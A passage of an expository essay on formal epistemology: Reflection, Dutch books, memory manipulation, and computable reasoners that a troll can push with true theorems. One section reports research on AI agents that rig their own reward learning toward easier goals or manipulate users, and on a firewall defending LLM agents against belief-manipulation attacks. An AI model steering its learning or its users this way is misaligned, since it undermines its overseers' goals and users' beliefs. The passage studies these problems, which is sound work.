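The corrected principle follows from the probability axioms, so anyone who accepts the axioms must accept it. But it helps Nora only if she already has an opinion about how likely the officer is to hypnotize her. Spohn (2023) remarks that philosophers know Reflection holds only under restrictions but have no clear idea how to amend it.

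### A Dutch book over two days

Van Fraassen's original argument for Reflection was a diachronic Dutch book, one whose bets take place at different times. A bookmaker who knows Nora's credences can make three deals with her, each at a price she considers fair at the time:

1. Today she sells him a ticket that pays $1 if the road is coming. They agree to cancel the sale unless she is certain of the road tomorrow. Given that condition her credence in the road is 0.68, so she charges $0.68.
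2. Today she also pays him $0.14 for a ticket that pays $0.32 if she is certain tomorrow, which she thinks has a probability of 0.44.
3. If she is certain tomorrow, he sells her a ticket on the road for $1.

If she becomes certain, the payoffs of the two tickets on the road cancel out. She sold one for $0.68 and bought the other for $1, and the second deal pays her the $0.32 difference, so she loses the $0.14 she paid for that deal. If she doesn't become certain, she loses the same $0.14. Her loss equals the gap between her expected later credence of 0.44 and her present credence of 0.30.

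David Lewis had used the same three steps to defend conditioning, with "she learns E" in place of "she becomes certain". This was awkward for most philosophers, who accept conditioning but reject Reflection. Christensen responded by denying that a person's beliefs at different times need to cohere, any more than two people's beliefs do. Briggs replied that nobody could plan or draw inferences if her beliefs at different times cohered no better than those of two strangers.

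Briggs instead separates incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because her beliefs can't both be true, while someone who believes *that* she believes both only doubts herself, perhaps with good evidence. To tell which of these a Dutch book exposes, Briggs holds the bets fixed and works out how they would turn out in every possible world, including worlds where the agent has other credences. Suppose Nora does not become certain, and so makes only today's two bets. In a world where the hypnotist succeeded and there was no road, those two bets would have earned her $0.68 + $0.32 − $0.14 = $0.86. Since they don't lose in every world, they expose only self-doubt. The bets against someone who violates conditioning do lose in every world, as long as she can't be mistaken about her evidence.

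According to Rescorla in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Nora doesn't face a sure loss, because the bookmaker has to know tomorrow whether she has become certain. If she has and he doesn't notice, he won't offer the third deal, and if there is no road she ends up with the same $0.86. People do misjudge one another's credences, and sometimes their own. Rescorla argues that an agent who follows a rule other than conditioning can face a sure loss even without a bookmaker who is infallible about her credences.

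Either reply is enough to clear Nora of irrationality. Anyone who foresees that somebody will tamper with her beliefs has to violate Reflection, so if violating it were irrational, it would be irrational to be on guard against manipulation.

### Learning without a proposition

A test that counted a change of credence as learning if it came from conditioning on some proposition, and as tampering otherwise, would be simpler, but it would rule out much honest learning along with the pill. Someone who glimpses a sofa in a dim room may become 70% confident that it is green without being able to state a proposition that captures what she saw and that she is now certain of. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a similar case, in which an agent has an imperfect temperature sensor, and thinks the agent should update by Jeffrey's rule on the possible temperatures.

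Richard Jeffrey's general position, radical probabilism, goes further than his rule. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes it as denying both that inquiry has an ideal, unbiased starting point and that only newly learned certainties can justify a change of belief. On this view, conditioning is right only when experience makes the agent certain of a proposition and leaves her credences conditional on that proposition unchanged. Jeffrey denied that this second requirement, called rigidity, holds in general. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, develops a rule for cases in which learning that something is true also changes one's view of how it is true. For example, if Nora learns that the cellar is wet in a way that makes a leaking pipe a more likely cause than the river, her credence in flooding given a wet cellar should fall.

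Brian Skyrms calls a belief change whose inner workings are hidden "black-box learning". Hypnosis can also change beliefs in a hidden way, so a radical probabilist needs some other way to distinguish it from learning, such as learning from a glimpse of a sofa. Skyrms and Simon Huttegger propose the expected-posterior rule. In their view, the rule is a good one for learning but not for belief change in general, so a foreseen change that breaks it isn't learning.

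Besides the Dutch book argument, Huttegger's *Reflection* (2017) gives two newer arguments for this. One is based on what makes credences accurate as estimates of truth values. The other starts from a theorem I. J. Good made well known in 1967, that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who conditions on it before choosing. The proof starts with the act that looks best to her now. Its expected utility is a weighted sum of her credences, so by the expected-posterior rule, the average of its later expected utilities equals its current one. After learning, she can still choose that act and will switch only if another looks better, so on average her expected utility can't fall.

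Conversely, Huttegger derives the averaging rule from the requirement that learning of any kind should never lead an agent to expect worse decisions, whatever decision she faces. The requirement has to cover every decision, as Nora's visit to the planning officer shows. Suppose the house is worth $20,000 more to her than its price if there is no road, and $30,000 less if there is. If she decides today, she buys, and expects to gain 0.7 × $20,000 − 0.3 × $30,000 = $5,000. If she waits, she buys only when an honest officer has shown her that there is no road, so she expects to gain 0.56 × $20,000 = $11,200. For this decision the visit is well worth the risk of hypnosis. But suppose that tomorrow, someone will offer her a $0.90 ticket that pays $1 if there is a road. At her present credence she would refuse it. After the visit she will buy it with probability 0.44 and win with probability 0.30,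 so she expects to lose 0.44 × $0.90 − $0.30, or about ten cents.

### What the criterion misses

Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, extends a theorem of Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell to show how much the rule can establish. Suppose an agent will move from her prior to one of several later credence functions, P1 to Pn. She could in principle have got there by conditioning if and only if some set of weights, adding up to 1, makes P1 to Pn average to her prior in every world. To prove the "if" part, attach a label i to each world and give every pair of a world and a label the probability

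weight of i × Pi(world).

Conditioning on label i then produces exactly Pi. The label represents what she learned, even if she has no words or concepts for it.

The theorem gives radical probabilists a precise replacement for "she conditioned on something". It also shows that a single change in credence reveals little about whether an agent has learned something. Diaconis and Zabell's original result covers a move to one later credence function, and with finitely many worlds, it requires only that nothing goes from probability 0 to a positive probability. Nora's jump from 0.2 to 0.99 meets this condition, since strong enough evidence could have produced it. To detect the pill's influence, one has to consider what other credences she might have ended up with. If she knew on Monday that she would wake up at 0.99 whatever was true, then the average of her possible later credences was 0.99 rather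 than 0.2.

The weights matter as well. After seeing the planning officer, Nora will have credence 1 or 0 in the road, and these average to 0.3 with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The visit breaks the rule only because she gives the two outcomes probabilities of 0.44 and 0.56. An observer who knew the possible outcomes but not the probabilities she gave them would find nothing wrong.

Tampering can also leave the average unchanged. Suppose a drug gives Nora credence 0.6 in the road half the time and credence 0 the other half, regardless of the council's decision. The average is 0.3, so the rule as applied to A is satisfied, although she has learned nothing. The drug still violates van Fraassen's version, because P(A given that my later credence is 0.6) is 0.3, not 0.6. It also violates the averaging version if Nora applies that version to propositions about herself. Her present credence in "the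 road is coming and I will be at 0.6" is 0.15. If she will know her own later credences, her later credence in that proposition will be 0.6 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.3.

Briggs discusses a milder case, in which an agent expects to overrate her evidence as often as she underrates it. Her errors cancel, so she satisfies Reflection, but only because she can't predict which way she will err. Huttegger claims only that the averaging rule is necessary for rational learning, and cases like these show that it isn't sufficient.

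All these tests also depend on what the agent expects. If Nora doesn't suspect on Monday that she will be given the pill, she expects her credence in flooding to stay around 0.2, and she satisfies every version of Reflection even while somebody drops the pill into her tea. She can use the criterion to refuse a drink only if she already suspects it.

### Tampering with memory

A manipulator can change someone's beliefs by influencing which memories come to mind, without erasing any. Leung (2026), in *Memory Manipulation*, models a person who recalls each of her memories with some probability and conditions on what she recalls. The manipulator makes memories that favour A easier to recall and the others harder. The person knows these probabilities and allows for them, but she doesn't know how many memories she has failed to recall.

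Leung's simplest case has a single memory. Suppose a customer starts with credence 0.5 that a brand of boots is good, and has had one experience of it. The experience was favourable with probability 0.8 if the brand is good and 0.2 if it is bad. She normally recalls the experience with probability 0.5. Advertising raises this to 0.9 if the experience was favourable and lowers it to 0.1 if it was unfavourable.

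| What she recalls | Chance without advertising | Her credence | Chance with advertising | Her credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable experience | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| An unfavourable experience | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The average is 0.5 both times. With advertising, a blank memory counts against the brand, since a good experience would probably have come to mind. But her chance of reaching 0.8 has gone up from 25% to 45%, which matters to a seller of expensive boots. Leung proves that the mean never changes, and that under fairly mild assumptions extreme beliefs in the favoured direction become more common. Under those assumptions, a seller whose price is high enough to attract only very confident buyers always gains from this kind of manipulation. The result about extreme beliefs depends on how the number of memories varies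 between people, and it can fail if very large memories are common enough.

The average matches what the customer believed before she had any experience of the boots. If she has just had a bad one, her credence is 0.2. Next month there is a nine in ten chance that she will recall nothing and be at 0.26. Otherwise she will recall the experience and stay at 0.2. She therefore expects to average about 0.25. This violates Reflection, so she can tell today that advertising and forgetting will raise her opinion of the brand. The average also stays unchanged only if she knows about the manipulation. If she thinks her recall is normal, a blank memory leaves her at 0.5, and her credence averages 0.62 across good and bad experiences.

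Leung shows that people with enough memories can become nearly certain of a falsehood even while correcting for the manipulation. Suppose the brand is bad and somebody has 100 experiences of it, 20 of them favourable. She recalls about 18 favourable ones and 8 unfavourable ones. Her correction depends on how many memories she would expect to have missed, and that number grows too slowly to offset the skew in what she recalls. But such people must be rare. She conditions on a signal she understands, so the bound derived for the prosecutor applies to her too, and from a prior of 0.5 she can reach 0.99 confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time. In this example, if the number of experiences follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten, she would need about 35 before the skewed recall outweighed her correction, and fewer than one customer in a billion has that many.

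### Biasing one's own inquiry

People can try to manipulate their own beliefs. Derek Parfit suggested that somebody who wants to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that this can't work on someone who is aware of what she is doing. He calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if one can expect it to increase the evidential support for that claim on average. A reader who knowingly picks a one-sided book has already allowed for the kind of arguments she expects to find. Given what she knows, the book will support its side only if its arguments are better than she expected, and she can't expect them to be better than she expects.

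Salow sets aside hypnosis and planned forgetting, which clearly work. For example, someone can ask a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular, knowing that she will have forgotten the request by then. He also thinks one-sided reading may well work in practice, but only because people fail to allow for how they chose their books.

Some philosophers hold that a person who sees a red wall has evidence that it is red, while a person fooled by a white wall under a red light has no evidence either way and can't tell that she lacks it. Salow imagines asking a well-informed friend to paint a white wall red if Salow is popular and to shine a red light on it if he isn't. On this view, if his credence that he is popular starts at 0.5, looking at the wall raises it to 1 if he is popular and leaves it at 0.5 if he isn't, so his expected credence is 0.75. Nobody could cheer himself up this way,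 so Salow concludes that a person's evidence must always settle what that evidence is. Without that assumption, even an agent who conditions perfectly can break the expected-posterior rule.

Schwarz (2025) argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that people who believe exactly what their present evidence supports are also in danger of manipulating themselves. In one example, a woman finds a lump in her neck that may be cancer. She has somebody build 100 duplicates of her, identical except that their lumps are all harmless. She can no longer tell from her evidence which of the 101 she is. If her credence in cancer was 0.5 and she now thinks she is equally likely to be any of the 101, it falls to 0.5 / 101, or about half a percent, even though her health hasn't changed.

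Schwarz's remedy is a conservative principle. Roughly, she shouldn't revise a belief because of news that she considered irrelevant to it beforehand. She always knew that building duplicates has no bearing on her lump, so she should stay at 0.5, even though her present evidence no longer supports this. The same principle would let the traveller to Shangri-La stay certain that she came through the mountains. It gives some protection against an attacker who destroys evidence, since the victim can keep the beliefs she based on that evidence. But it doesn't protect her from beliefs he has already planted, because she will keep those too unless she has reason to doubt how she got them.

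### Learning processes in AI systems

The problem of self-biased inquiry arises in AI when a system has to learn its goal while pursuing it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their own reward function, the rule that scores their behaviour, while trying to maximize it. Such an agent may steer its learning towards a reward that is easy to earn, refuse to learn, or make choices that are worse according to every reward function it considers possible.

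Suppose a household robot has to find out whether the family wants it to cook or to clean, and cooking is easier. There is a 90% chance that the father will say cooking if asked, and a 50% chance that the mother will. By choosing whom to ask, the robot can change what it expects to learn. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent can't steer it towards an easier reward in this way. They call it uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment, such as what the family wanted all along. They prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

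This is close to the relation between conditioning and the averaging rule. Learning about a fixed fact guarantees the right average, and Huttegger's labels show that anything with the right average could have been learning about some fact, though not necessarily the one we care about. A robot that settles the question by tossing a coin gets the answer "cooking" half the time, just as it would by asking the mother, but it learns only how the coin landed.

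*The limits of corrigibility*, an essay on AI systems that are supposed to keep their users in control, concludes that techniques against rigging can at best make a system's manipulation of a person "a random walk rather than a goal directed process". Undirected manipulation can still take someone a long way from where she started. The essay also doubts that forbidding specific methods would be enough, because a sufficiently persuasive system could get the same result through a pleasant conversation.

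*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the more practical proposal that AI agents built on language models store each belief with its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of the source, and a score for how open it is to manipulation. A "cognitive firewall" would then limit or reject any update that is large, poorly supported by evidence, and aimed at a vulnerable belief. When several agents agree, the system would check whether their sources are independent before giving their agreement any weight.

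Unlike the averaging rule, this can be applied to a single update, because the record includes what produced the change as well as its size. Li and colleagues report early results from a prototype. On 1,013 test cases of deception involving images and text, another language model judged 67.92% of a model's answers unsafe when the model answered directly and 8.19% when it used the firewall. The firewall wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 attacks on agents that use tools and memory, the agent picked the attacker's tool 6.5% of the time without the firewall and never with it.

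These figures measure unsafe answers and actions, not whether the agents' beliefs became more accurate. In the proposed design, a language model turns each incoming message into a suggested update, and an attacker might be able to mislead that model too. An advocate who reports five real heads and leaves out five tails would probably get past the firewall, because he has good evidence for everything he says. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the extra layer could be brittle or block too much, and that a system which estimates how easily a user's beliefs can be changed threatens the user's mental privacy. An attacker who obtained those estimates would know which beliefs to target first.

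## Can true theorems alone push a credence anywhere?

When Nora's friend pointed out that 23 × 89 = 2047, her credence that she would win the raffle dropped to 0, as it should have. But proofs can also mislead. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski shows that a "troll" who chooses which theorems to prove to a mathematician can push her credence in many mathematical claims as close to 0 or 1 as he likes, and then push it back. The troll never says anything false, and the mathematician can check every proof. The attack works only if credences are assigned to sentences, because a proof changes nothing in a model that assigns them to sets of worlds.

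Demski's mathematician conditions perfectly on whatever she learns. Her only limitation is that her credences are computable, meaning that an algorithm that always halts can calculate any of them to any desired accuracy. This limitation is enough for the troll, even though it is so weak that the algorithm may take billions of years.

### Theorems that no algorithm can be sure of

Suppose the mathematician reasons about Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. A theorem is a sentence provable from these axioms, and a refutable sentence is one whose negation is a theorem. If the axioms are consistent, some sentences are neither.

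Ideally, she would be certain of every theorem. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) explains that the output of any program that eventually halts can be proved in Peano arithmetic. She would have to be certain of all these outputs, including those of programs that nobody could ever finish running.

No algorithm can meet this demand, even with unlimited time. It could search for a proof or a refutation before giving a credence, but if a sentence has neither, the search never ends, so the algorithm has to stop at some point and guess. No algorithm can answer yes to every provable sentence and no to every refutable one, even if either answer is allowed for the rest.

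In *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, Scott Aaronson gives a short proof about programs that either accept their input, reject it or run forever. He later learned that it was much like one in Stephen Kleene's 1967 textbook. Suppose an algorithm G always halts and correctly predicts whether a program will accept or reject its input, except that it may predict either for a program that runs forever. We can use G to write a program, Q, that takes the text of any program, uses G to predict what that program does with its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When Q runs on its own text, it halts because G does, so G's prediction about Q must be correct. But Q does the opposite of what G predicts, so G can't exist.

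An algorithm that separated the provable sentences from the refutable ones would give us a G. If a program accepts its input, we can turn the record of its run into a proof in Peano arithmetic of the sentence "this program accepts", and if it rejects, into a refutation. We could therefore give that sentence to the separating algorithm and use its answer as the prediction. Logicians call the provable and the refutable sentences recursively inseparable for this reason. Adding more axioms doesn't help. As a commenter on Jessica Taylor's *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* notes, the same difficulty arises in set theory and in any other theory that can express arithmetic.

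If a computable credence function gave every theorem of Peano arithmetic a credence of 1, it would give every refutable sentence 0, and we could separate the two by computing each credence to within a tenth. No algorithm can separate them, so no computable credence function is coherent relative to Peano arithmetic. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) states the same conclusion for rich theories in general. The mathematician can still be coherent relative to propositional logic, where truth tables settle every question in finite time. But however long she has studied, she still doubts some theorems and has credences in sentences whose consequences she hasn't yet seen.

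### Halving the odds

Demski credits the simplest trolling theorem mainly to Scott Garrabrant. It makes three assumptions about the mathematician's credence function P:

- P is computable.
- P is coherent relative to propositional logic.
- P gives no theorem a credence of 0.

The last assumption ensures that she can condition on whatever the troll proves. All three assumptions still hold after she conditions on a theorem. The last one holds because two theorems joined by "and" make another theorem, so learning one theorem never reduces her credence in another to 0. The troll can therefore repeat his moves as often as he likes.

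Let x be any sentence with credence strictly between 0 and 1. To lower that credence, the troll needs a theorem t that she doubts supposing x is true, with P(t given x) at most 1/2. Suppose every theorem had a credence above 0.51 given x. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a credence below 0.49 given x. An algorithm could then compute any sentence's credence given x to within 0.005 and answer yes if the result is above 0.5 and no otherwise. This would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no algorithm can do. So some theorem has a credence of at most 0.51 given x.

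Demski uses 1/2 itself as the dividing line. This leaves a small gap in the argument, because an algorithm that computes a number more and more accurately may never determine whether it is above 1/2 or exactly 1/2. Applying the argument twice closes the gap. Call the theorem just found t1. If its credence given x is still above 1/2, there is another theorem, t2, with a credence of at most 0.51 given both x and t1. The theorem "t1 and t2" then has a credence of at most 0.51 × 0.51, or about 0.26, given x. A troll who knows how to compute P can find a suitable t by listing theorems and checking her credence in each, though this may take a very long time if she already knows the easy ones.

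The troll then proves "x implies t" to her. This is a theorem because t is one, and a provable sentence follows from anything. In propositional logic, "x implies t" rules out only the case in which x is true and t is false. If x is false, the implication is certain to hold, and if x is true, it holds exactly when t does. Its likelihood ratio is therefore P(t given x) divided by 1, and the odds form of conditioning gives

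new odds on x = old odds on x × P(t given x) ≤ half the old odds on x.

Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 in x and 0.5 in t and considers them independent.

| | At the start | After a proof of "x implies t" | After a proof of t as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and t | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| x and not t | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| not x and t | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| not x and not t | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |
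| Credence in x | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The troll could have proved t itself, which would have left her credence in x at 0.5. Instead, he lowers it to 1/3 by proving a weaker statement and withholding t, much as the coin advocate reported the heads and left out the tails.

If she gives each theorem he uses a credence of exactly 1/2, given x and what she has already learned, her odds on x start at 1:1 and halve with each proof. Her credence in x is 1/3 after one proof, 1/5 after two, 1/33 after five and 1/1025, or about 0.001, after ten.

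To raise her credence in x, he uses the same method on not-x. He finds a theorem s with P(s given not x) at most 1/2 and proves "not x implies s". This at least halves the odds on not-x, so it at least doubles the odds on x. Ten such proofs bring her from 0.001 back to 0.5, and another ten take her to 0.999. (He does have to avoid theorems with a credence of 0 given x on the way down. One of those would reduce x to 0, and she could never recover.)

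The expected-posterior rule still holds for P when the mathematician's credence jumps from 0.001 to 0.999. The rule implies that a signal she understands can produce such a jump only about one time in a thousand. Before those twenty proofs, her credence that all twenty implications are true is 1/1024, because she thinks that if x is false, at least one of them is probably false too. The troll knows that all twenty are theorems. Her expected posterior is an average that includes mathematically impossible outcomes, and she doesn't know which ones are impossible.

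Demski's everyday analogue is the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice states, roughly, that one can pick a member from every set in any collection of non-empty sets at once. Together with the other usual axioms of set theory, it implies that one can divide a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Suppose a student has a credence of 0.8 in the axiom, but thinks there is only a 1/4 chance that a ball can be doubled this way if the axiom is true. When she sees the proof that the axiom implies the doubling, her odds on the axiom fall from 4:1 to 1:1, and her credence falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

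The student's reaction is reasonable. The doubling doesn't follow from the other axioms alone, so she has learned what accepting the axiom of choice commits her to. The troll's theorem t, by contrast, follows from the axioms of arithmetic without x, so his proof of "x implies t" would work for any x. But the mathematician hasn't seen the proof of t, so to her, t looks like a surprising consequence of x.

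### Conditioning on provability

Demski's own theorem concerns a mathematician who conditions on "t is provable" instead of on t. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, he had argued that a reasoner should treat a proof from somebody else's computer the same way as one from her own theorem prover, because both are evidence that t is provable.

To learn anything about t from this fact, she has to accept that provable sentences are true. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, one can't prove this general principle within it. Demski therefore has her credences obey GLS, a logic of provability that includes the principle. He rejected the related logic GL, which doesn't allow the step from "t is provable" to t. A reasoner who based her credences on GL would also wrongly believe that every sentence is either provable or refutable. An algorithm can decide what follows from what in GLS, so credences can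 be both computable and coherent relative to it.

He also showed how to construct such a credence function. An algorithm draws sentences at random and keeps each one that is consistent in GLS with those it has already kept. The credence in a sentence is the probability that the algorithm will eventually keep it. Demski left open whether these credences would converge as the reasoner learned more theorems. The trolling theorem shows that they might not if the theorems can arrive in any order.

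In this version, the troll targets the sentence "x is irrefutable", which must have a credence strictly between 0 and 1. By the same argument as before, there is a theorem t such that, given that x is irrefutable, her credence that t is irrefutable is at most 1/2. The troll shows her a proof of "x implies t", and she conditions on the fact that this sentence is provable. If x is refutable, "x implies t" is certain to be provable, because a refutable sentence provably implies anything. If x is irrefutable, "x implies t" can be provable only if t is irrefutable too, since a refutation of t would then give a refutation of x. So the likelihood ratio is again at most 1/2.

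A refutable sentence is false, by the principle that provable sentences are true. Her credence in x therefore can't be higher than her credence that x is irrefutable, and the troll lowers both. If she starts with a credence of 0.6 that x is irrefutable, ten proofs reduce it to 0.0015 or less, and her credence in x can be no higher. To raise her credence in x, the troll uses the same method to lower her credence in not-x.

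This mathematician is slightly better protected than Garrabrant's. The troll can lower her credence in x only if she thinks x might be refutable, and can raise it only if she thinks x might be provable but isn't sure. If she is certain that x is neither provable nor refutable, these moves don't work. Garrabrant's troll can move any credence that isn't already 0 or 1.

For some sentences with neither a proof nor a refutation, the troll can keep pushing the mathematician's credence up and down for as long as he likes. Otherwise, she would eventually rule out either a proof or a refutation of every sentence, and one could use this to separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no algorithm can do. The troll can succeed even if he doesn't control everything she learns. If an honest teacher is also giving her theorems in an order of his own, the troll can slip proofs in between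 them, pushing the credence close to 0 and then close to 1, and closer each time, so that it never settles.

The troll can also move her credence in many sentences that her axioms prove or refute, which matters even if one doesn't care much what she believes about questions they leave open. Her credence in a provable or refutable sentence will settle at 1 or 0 once she sees the proof or refutation, but she may be 99.9% confident of a claim the day before somebody refutes it.

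### A troll she can predict

After the first theorem, somebody at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested to Demski that the mathematician's mistake was to ignore how the troll chose his theorems. The remedy would be to condition on "he told me X" instead of on X, as is usual with selected evidence. Demski found the suggestion reasonable but didn't yet know how to model it.

He also hoped that a troll would need more computing power than his victim. If the mathematician could predict the troll's next theorem, she would already be nearly certain of it, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and learning it would barely change the credence the troll was targeting.

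In May 2016, he showed that prediction doesn't protect her even from a very simple troll. This troll lists all the theorems of Peano arithmetic in some order, t1, t2, t3, ..., and proves "x implies t1", "x implies t2" and so on in that order. The troll doesn't know her credences or look for theorems she doubts.

The proof is easiest to follow when a mathematician conditions on the implications themselves. After n of them, her odds on x are her original odds multiplied by the probability, given x, that the first n theorems are all true. This probability never rises as n grows. Suppose it levelled off above 0. We could then use P to generate a complete set of opinions about arithmetic at random. We would go through the sentences in turn, accepting each with the probability P gives it, conditional on x and our earlier choices, and otherwise rejecting it. With positive probability, the result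 would contain every theorem, and so be a complete and consistent extension of the axioms.

But no algorithm, even one that can toss coins, has a positive probability of producing such an extension. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, attribute this result to earlier work and reprove a stronger one, that the probability of producing even the first n answers of such an extension stays below a computable bound that goes to 0 as n grows. So the probability in the troll's formula can't level off above 0, and the odds on x shrink towards 0. The same reasoning applies to a mathematician who conditions on provability, as long as she starts with some credence that x is refutable.

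Her odds can fall toward 0 even if each theorem surprises her less than the one before. If the likelihood ratios were 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, they would approach 1, but after 999 proofs her odds would be a thousandth of their original value. Ratios of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on also approach 1, but they would never bring her odds below half of their original value. To be safe, she would have to learn the troll's pattern fast enough for the product of the ratios to stay above some positive number, and the proof shows that she can't.

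This is odd, because the troll might be listing theorems by a quick and simple rule, while she might have a very powerful method for predicting sequences. Demski concludes that building such a method into her credences must fail in one of three ways: the credences become uncomputable, they become incoherent, or the method is too weak to approach certainty about a pattern that never breaks.

Extra computing power helps her only if she uses it to prove theorems herself. If she already knows t, the troll's proof of "x implies t" teaches her nothing. She is safe if she stays ahead of him while working in her usual order, but if she rushes to prove whatever she expects him to use next, he still decides what she learns.

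Unlike the judge in the courtroom example, who was protected by knowing how the prosecutor had designed his investigation, the mathematician can know the troll's whole procedure and still lose all her confidence in x. This vulnerability applies to reasoners who condition on theorems or on their provability. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) reports that Sam Eisenstat later found a computable prior that also accounts for the order in which proofs arrive, and that no troll can push its credences all the way to 0 or 1.

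### Misleading oneself

Demski worried more about mathematicians trolling themselves than about the unlikely threat of a hostile expert who knows their credence function. Theories of mathematical uncertainty often give the reasoner a theorem prover that supplies one theorem after another, like the slow deductive process in *Logical Induction* (2016). A bad order of proofs has the same effect whether a troll chose it or the theorem prover happened to produce it. For example, someone trying to refute x will naturally derive one consequence of x after another. If she conditions on each implication as she finds it, her credence in x can fall a long way, even if all those consequences were provable without x.

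A commenter on Demski's theorem asked whether it would help to balance the search, so that whenever the theorem prover finds a proof of "x implies t", it also finds one of "not x implies t". The commenter expected the credence in x to fluctuate within a limited range. The two implications together are equivalent to t, so the pair has the same effect as a proof of t alone, and in the example with four cases it returns the mathematician's credence to 0.5. This stops the troll's trick but doesn't guarantee that her credence in an undecided sentence will settle, because t may be more probable given x than given not-x, and the next theorem may be less probable given x. In May 2016, Demski didn't know whether any order of proofs would make such credences converge.

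He found the result "concerning but not yet totally damning" for his approach, because he thought there was a strong argument for conditioning on proofs. He thought an agent who expected to respond to proofs in some other way would disagree with her later self about which plans were good. She would then want to rewrite herself to condition on them, even if this made her easier to troll.

In June 2016, he identified two mistakes in this argument. He had wanted the mathematician to treat all theorem provers alike, but coherence relative to GLS doesn't achieve this. She can imagine a future in which she thinks she has a proof of t although t isn't provable, and nothing in GLS connects having a proof with being provable. To connect them, she would have to trust her own theorem prover in a way that doesn't extend to anybody else's.

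He had also confused two ways in which an agent can approve of her later credences. She may expect to condition, so that her later credences will equal her present ones conditional on whatever evidence she will have seen. Or she may just think that plans based on her later credences will be good. Obeying a form of van Fraassen's Reflection principle is enough for the second kind of approval. Reflection implies conditioning only if she can predict exactly how she will respond to each piece of evidence. An agent who is uncertain about mathematics usually can't, because her response will depend on calculations she hasn't done yet.

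She can therefore trust a later self who responds to proofs by some rule other than conditioning, and she has no reason to rewrite herself. Demski's doubts do not refute the trolling theorems, and Garrabrant's version does not use GLS. But the doubts remove much of the reason to think that a good reasoner must respond to proofs in the way that makes trolling possible.

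## Can a computable reasoner be protected from misleading proofs, and at what cost?

The troll succeeded because the mathematician conditioned on the implications he proved. Under Sam Eisenstat's prior, she conditions instead on the fact that "x implies t" is, say, the seventh sentence announced to her when the troll proves it. If x is false, the implication must be true, but it was far from certain to be the seventh announcement, because countless other sentences could have taken its place.

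This change protects her from the troll, but she can no longer learn from patterns in what she hears. The main alternative, logical induction, learns from patterns, but its credences can be incoherent and badly wrong on any particular day.

### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* starts from a fixed probability distribution over sentences, μ, which gives every sentence some positive probability. An imaginary process uses μ to write an endless list:

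1. Draw a sentence from μ.
2. If propositional logic alone shows that it contradicts the sentences already on the list, discard it and draw again.
3. Otherwise, add it to the list and return to the first step.

The mathematician's credence in a sentence s is the probability that s will appear on the list. Demski had already used a process like this. Eisenstat's idea was to treat the list as the sequence of things the mathematician will be told. If she has heard n − 1 announcements and somebody now proves s to her, she conditions on "s is the n-th sentence on the list" by fixing the first n entries and letting the process continue from there.

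This is a simple way to condition on "he told me X" instead of on X. She models the speaker as someone who draws sentences at random from μ and never contradicts himself. This model protects her from the troll even though it is wrong about him.

Suppose the announcements so far leave s undecided, meaning that neither s nor not-s follows from them by propositional logic. The next sentence on the list will be s with probability at least μ(s), since discarding other sentences can only make s more likely. Her credence in s is therefore at least μ(s). Likewise, the next sentence will be not-s with probability at least μ(not s), and after that, s can never join the list. So as long as s is undecided,

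μ(s) ≤ P(s) ≤ 1 − μ(not s).

The argument holds whatever the earlier announcements were, so it doesn't matter how the troll chose them. If μ(s) is 0.05 and μ(not s) is 0.02, her credence in s stays between 0.05 and 0.98 until somebody proves or disproves s. Her odds on s therefore range from 1:19 to 49:1, so no series of proofs that leaves s undecided can multiply them by more than 19 × 49 = 931.

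Her credences are also computable. She can use truth tables to check whether a finite set of sentences is contradictory, and she knows in advance roughly how many draws she needs to consider. With these numbers, each draw settles s with probability at least 0.07, so the chance that a hundred draws all fail to settle it is below one in a thousand.

A small example shows how much weaker the troll becomes. Suppose μ divides almost all its probability equally among x, ten theorems t1 to t10, and the negations of these eleven sentences. The troll proves "x implies t1". Four sentences now matter to x, and each is equally likely to come up first:

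- If x comes up, it joins the list.
- If not-x comes up, x can't join the list.
- If not-t1 comes up, x can't join either, because x implies t1.
- If t1 comes up, the implication makes no further difference, and x has a probability of 1/2 again.

Her credence in x is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.375. The same reasoning gives her credence after more implications.

| Implications the troll has proved | Credence in x if she conditions on the implications | Credence in x under Eisenstat's prior |
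|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.292 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 |

Under Eisenstat's prior, "x implies t1" lowers the reasoner's credence in x only because not-t1 might come up before x does. To keep lowering it at this rate, the troll would need infinitely many theorems whose negations are each as likely to come up as x. That is impossible because the probabilities in μ add up to 1.

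### Why the credences settle

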